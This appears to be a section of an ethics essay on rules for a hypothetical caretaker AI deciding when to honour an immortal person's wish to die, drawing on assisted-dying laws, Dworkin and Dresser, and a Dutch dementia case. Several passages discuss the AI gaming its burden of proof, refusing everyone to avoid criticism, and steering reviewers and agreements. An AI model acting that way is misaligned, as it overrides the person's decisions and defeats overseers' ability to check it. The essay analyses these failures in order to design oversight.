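Under a fixed waiting period, Ilse asks to die, a set time passes, and the AI lets her die if she still wants to. This doesn't require a forecast, so she knows the date in advance and the AI can't postpone it by revising an estimate.

Many assisted-dying laws include such a period. The table gives examples from *A Comprehensive Descriptive Matrix for the Restrictiveness of International Assisted Dying Programs* (2026), an appendix to a note in the Harvard Law Review. The Canadian exception comes from the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-7* (2020), which explains the bill behind the current rule.

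| Place | Minimum wait | Exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oregon | 15 days after the first spoken request | The patient is likely to die sooner |
| Spain | 15 days | The patient is about to lose the capacity to decide |
| Belgium | One month | The wait applies only if death is clearly not near |
| Austria | 12 weeks | Two weeks for terminal illness |
| Canada | 90 days if death is not reasonably foreseeable | The patient is about to lose capacity, and the assessment can be finished sooner |
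| Netherlands | None | |

Canada used to require ten days of reflection before an assisted death from people whose deaths were foreseeable, but dropped this in 2021. According to the Department of Justice Canada, health workers and experts had reported that the ten days often prolonged suffering and protected no one, because these patients had usually thought about their decision for a long time. The 90 days for other patients are meant to give the people assessing them time to look for treatments and services that might relieve their suffering. *No Loitering*, a reply to a 2023 paper that used several names for this period, argues that it is for assessment and only incidentally for reflection.

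American states have been shortening their waiting periods for medical aid in dying from the original 15 days, to accommodate patients who are close to death or whose illness is advancing quickly (Petrie-Flom Center, *New York Enacts Medical Aid in Dying*, 2026). New York and Illinois chose five days, and California requires 48 hours, though Delaware's recent law still requires 15 days. The Illinois law was in force by September 2026 (Associated Press, *She lived to see ‘Deb’s law’ take effect*, 2026). England and Wales have no such waiting period because Parliament rejected an assisted-dying bill that month (Euronews, *UK Parliament votes down assisted dying bill in England and Wales*, 2026).

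A participant in an online discussion about immortality suggested a much longer delay of two thousand years between someone's decision to die and that decision becoming final, so that nobody could die because of an accident or a passing mood. Another participant had pointed out that an immortal with even a one-in-a-billion chance per minute of wrongly choosing death would die after about two thousand years on average.

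The delay would outlast a mood. But the participant wanted people to be able to die to escape a future of unrelieved suffering, and anyone facing that future would first have to endure 2,000 years of it. One could defend the number as proportional to life expectancy. Oregon's 15 days are about 8% of six months, the most its patients can expect to live, and 8% of a 25,000-year life is 2,000 years. However, being able to live for millennia doesn't make a person's moods last longer or the search for alternatives take longer.

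Some laws, such as those in Austria, Belgium and Canada, set longer waits for people who are further from death. This seems reasonable, since those people have more life to lose and are less likely to die while waiting. Still, the longest wait in the comparison is 90 days, and Ilse has been asking for almost fifty times as long.

The AI can judge whether a waiting period is too long by looking at when people change their minds. Suppose that 1,000 people wait for a year, and 150 change their minds in the first six months and 3 in the last six. If each recovery counts as a gain of 20 and each unwanted year as a loss of 1, the last six months produce a gain of 60 and a loss of about 424 for the other 847 people. If people are still changing their minds at a steady rate when the period ends, it may be too short.

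### Asking more than once

Ilse might make a single request on an unusual day, so the AI could require several. Most American assisted-dying laws require two spoken requests. The AI could ask her once a month for a year whether she wants to die, and let her die if she says yes at least ten times. If the answers are independent, someone who wants to die on 95% of days would pass about 98% of the time, and someone who wants to die on half of them would pass about 2% of the time. Requiring all twelve would be a poor choice, because the first person would pass only 54% of the time.

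Real answers are not independent, however. A depression that lasts a year could produce twelve consistent requests, so counting requests can't replace examining the person's state of mind. She should also be asked at long enough intervals that she isn't just repeating her last answer.

People may also stop asking because asking is too hard. New York requires patients to make their spoken request in an audio or video recording. The Petrie-Flom Center warns that this could be impossible for some people with ALS, up to 95% of whom lose the ability to meet their needs through natural speech. An AI that counted silence as a change of mind would make the same mistake as counting the Dutch patients who gave up on a slow procedure as recovered. To check, someone should ask the people who dropped out whether they now want to live. If many still want to die, the AI is measuring people's ability to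 keep asking rather than whether they have changed their minds.

### Making the AI justify the delay

Another limit shifts the burden of proof over time. At first, Ilse has to show that she understands her choice and that her wish to die is settled. After an agreed period, the AI has to show why she should keep waiting, and if it can't, it lets her die.

Crutchfield and colleagues hold that sufficient evidence can always overturn a default, so a default in favour of life that no evidence could overturn would be a ban. Hospitals also presume that patients can make their own decisions. Ilse's case therefore involves two defaults, one for keeping her alive and one for letting her decide. Shifting the burden of proof gives the second more weight as time passes.

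The designers could, for example, require that 61 of 100 extrapolations endorse her death in the first year, and two fewer each year after that. Her 55 would then be enough from the start of the fourth year. The checks on whether her choice is informed and voluntary should not become easier to pass over time, since waiting doesn't make a confused person less confused.

The main weakness is that the AI produces most of the evidence. It can run more extrapolations, find a few new objections and announce that it has met its burden. The designers could require each extension to rest on something the AI didn't know at the previous one. If the AI only rewords its first-year reasons in the fifth year, the burden hasn't shifted in practice. It would also be suspicious if the AI met its burden in 990 of 1,000 cases.

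### Giving distant extrapolations less weight

Some of Ilse's extrapolated selves are similar to her, while others have been through centuries of simulated reflection and want things she can't understand. The AI could give less weight to the selves least like her. This fits Yudkowsky's view that an extrapolated wish becomes less reliable as it gets harder to explain to the actual person.

Suppose a close run counts as 1 and a distant one as 0.2. If 45 of the 55 runs that endorse death are close, but only 15 of the 45 that oppose it, the weighted totals are 47 and 21. Death then has 69% of the weight, enough to pass a threshold of 61%. But if only 25 of the 55 are close, and 35 of the 45, the totals are 31 and 37, and life has more weight. Weighting runs by closeness can therefore settle a split caused by differences in distance, but it doesn't guarantee that the waiting ends.

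Giving less weight to distant runs can do the most damage when someone is in a crisis. The runs closest to a person in despair share much of the despair, while more distant ones may have recovered from it. Discounting the distant runs would discard the correction the person most needs. The AI should therefore measure distance by how hard a run's reasons are to explain, not by how different its mood or conclusion is. If people readily accept a discounted run's reasons once they hear them, the AI has given that run too little weight.

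The AI could also limit the gain in the stopping rule by giving less weight to distant years of Ilse's future, as McMahan's view allows. If each year of recovered life is worth 1 and counts for 5% less than the year before, an endless life is worth 20. With a discount of 0.01% a year, it is worth 10,000. Whether the AI waits about two years or ten therefore depends on the discount rate. If a small change in that rate adds centuries to the wait, the designers need a fixed limit as well.

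### Giving the present person the casting vote

If the AI consults the extrapolations again when a waiting period ends and finds them still divided, the tiebreaker will start another wait. Giving the present Ilse a casting vote prevents this, because her own answer then decides if the extrapolations are still divided and she has passed the checks on her choice.

An example in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, supports this. A Jehovah's Witness has signed a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. When he needs a transfusion, he is still competent and pleads for it. Dworkin thinks doctors should give it to him, even if they are confident that he will be appalled the next day, because his plea is a fresh exercise of his right to run his own life. Ignoring the plea would treat him as no longer in charge of his life.

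The man's request to live makes it easier to agree with Dworkin, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that request. Dworkin also accepts that a competent patient may refuse an amputation that would save their life.

Dworkin also distinguishes what a person actually decided from what others think the person would have decided. What others think may be evidence of what is good for the person, but following it is not a way of respecting their autonomy. By this standard, Ilse's request is her actual decision, and her 100 extrapolations are only evidence about her interests.

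The vote should never override a person's request to live. If Ilse asks to live, the AI should keep her alive even if all 100 runs endorse her death. Otherwise, an AI that trusted its models too much could let someone die against their stated wishes.

The reliability of a person's casting vote depends on the conditions in which they cast it. The AI has known Ilse for a long time and could influence her answer, perhaps without intending to. If 60 of 100 people choose death when the AI asks them alone, but only 40 do when a friend is present, the AI can't treat either result as reflecting their own decisions until it knows why the results differ.

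### Agreements made in advance

Ilse could also set the terms long before she wants to die. At 200, she might agree that if she ever asks to die, the AI should make her wait five years and then let her die. Unlike the tiebreaker, this delay would have her consent. But it is unclear what the AI should do if she later disagrees with her own terms.

Philosophers and lawyers have argued about this mostly in connection with dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who painted the same picture every day and didn't seem to remember people's names, but struck a medical student as remarkably happy. He asked readers to imagine that she had earlier signed a document refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia.

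Dworkin thought that respect for her autonomy required following the document. He thought autonomy matters because it lets people shape their whole life according to their own values, including any period when they can no longer make such choices. He admitted that this view was austere, since the same reasoning would require denying care to someone with dementia who pleads for it. He allowed that there might be humane reasons to give the care anyway, but held that doing so would violate the person's autonomy.

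The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed, arguing in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should sometimes disregard such a document if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she adds that people tend to overestimate how much an illness will reduce their wellbeing, and that a patient may have forgotten the values behind the document and now care about other things. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* replies that people constantly make decisions without knowing how they will turn out, so Margo's ignorance of life with dementia is no reason to ignore her choice.

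Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between these two, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains. A patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may be too confused to run her own life but still value her family or helping others. Jaworska thinks that as long as the patient can value things, her present values should count and others should help her act on them. Dworkin would follow her earlier wishes, because the patient can no longer direct her own life.

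Because Ilse is competent, the dispute matters less in her case. Dworkin gives the earlier decision priority only after someone has lost the capacity to revise it, and Dresser's objections support the present person in any case. While she remains competent, neither view gives the AI a good reason to hold her to a promise to live that she made at 80. If she loses her capacity, the AI will have to choose between the two views.

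A Dutch case shows how badly an agreement with unclear terms can work. Buijsen (2022), in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, describes a 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease who didn't want to spend years in a nursing home with dementia, as her mother had. In her first written request, she asked to be euthanized when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was still somewhat competent. In a later version, she asked for euthanasia when she considered the time right. At home she often said that she wanted to die, "but not now". After she moved to a nursing home, she told her doctor several times that things weren't bad enough yet. By then she could no longer make the decision, and the doctor ended her life on the basis of the written request.

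A review committee then found that the written versions conflicted and that the doctor should have erred on the side of caution, since death is irreversible. One disciplinary board reprimanded her, and another reduced the reprimand to a warning. A criminal court found that she had acted with due care. In April 2020 the Supreme Court upheld the criminal court's judgment and overturned the warning.

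The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) held that doctors may interpret a written request in the light of other evidence about what the patient intended. A patient's later words or behaviour can still rule out euthanasia if they show that her condition is not the one the request described. But as Buijsen explains, the court did not think that statements she made after losing capacity automatically withdrew the request. Buijsen thinks this interpretation may be right but that the court failed to show it, because it relied on old parliamentary debates and never mentioned the rights to life and private life. Later that year the guidance for Dutch doctors became less strict, according to DutchNews.nl's *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (2020).

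The review committee's reasoning closely resembles the tiebreaker. It is more convincing in the woman's case than in Ilse's, because the woman could no longer explain which version she meant, whereas the AI can ask Ilse. Canada also gives later refusals more force. Under its 2021 law, some patients who expect to lose capacity can consent in advance to an assisted death on a particular day, but any refusal or resistance, even through sounds or gestures alone, cancels the arrangement.

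An agreement with Ilse should therefore specify what starts the wait, how long it lasts, who decides whether the conditions are met, and what would cancel it. "When I consider the time right" is not enough if she might lose the ability to judge that. She should be able to cancel her consent to die at any time. If she could cancel the five-year wait just as easily, it wouldn't bind her, but Dworkin's example of the Jehovah's Witness suggests that a competent person shouldn't be bound by an old document. A reasonable compromise would be to enforce a short wait that she chose herself, treat any longer wait as advice, and never let the AI extend it.

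If most people object to their own terms when those terms take effect, the AI should stop relying on such agreements. It would also be worrying if 950 of 1,000 people had signed the AI's suggested wording unchanged, because the agreements would mostly reflect the AI's preferences.

### Review by someone other than the AI

Ilse could appeal to a panel of people, or to another AI, with the power to end the wait. An outside reviewer has no stake in defending the caretaker's earlier decisions and may notice errors that the caretaker repeats in every extrapolation.

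The choice of cases to review matters as much as the reviewer's independence. Dutch committees examine cases only after a doctor has ended a life, which may teach doctors something but can't help that patient. Spain requires a committee to review each case beforehand. Neither arrangement would be enough for Ilse if the reviewers looked only at decisions to end a life. A caretaker AI that had to justify those decisions but not its refusals could avoid all criticism by refusing everyone. The reviewers should therefore examine a sample of refusals too, and anyone still waiting should be able to ask for a review.

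The reviewers may also depend on the AI for all their information. If it chooses which of the 100 runs to show them and how to describe them, their agreement means little. They should talk to Ilse themselves and be able to order new runs. An AI reviewer with the same training as the caretaker might miss the same errors. To test the reviewers, someone could include 20 cases with deliberate errors, half favouring death and half favouring life. If the reviewers approve nearly all of them, they are not a real check. If they catch only the errors that favour death, they are adding to the caretaker's bias.

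Human reviewers will sometimes disagree, as the five Dutch rulings show. The designers should limit the number of appeals and say what happens if the reviewers can't agree by a set date. Otherwise the review itself could keep Ilse waiting indefinitely.

### A checklist for any version of the rule

- When does the waiting begin, and can the AI restart it?
- What is the longest that someone with a settled wish to die could have to wait?
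- What does the AI expect to learn during that time, and by when?
- Who decides if the extrapolations are still divided at the end?
- Would more extrapolations, more questions or a longer possible future make it harder for the person to die?
- Can the person choose to live at any point, whatever the extrapolations favour?
- Does someone outside the AI examine both deaths and refusals, using evidence that the AI did not select?
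- What results would show that the rule is failing, and who could then change it?
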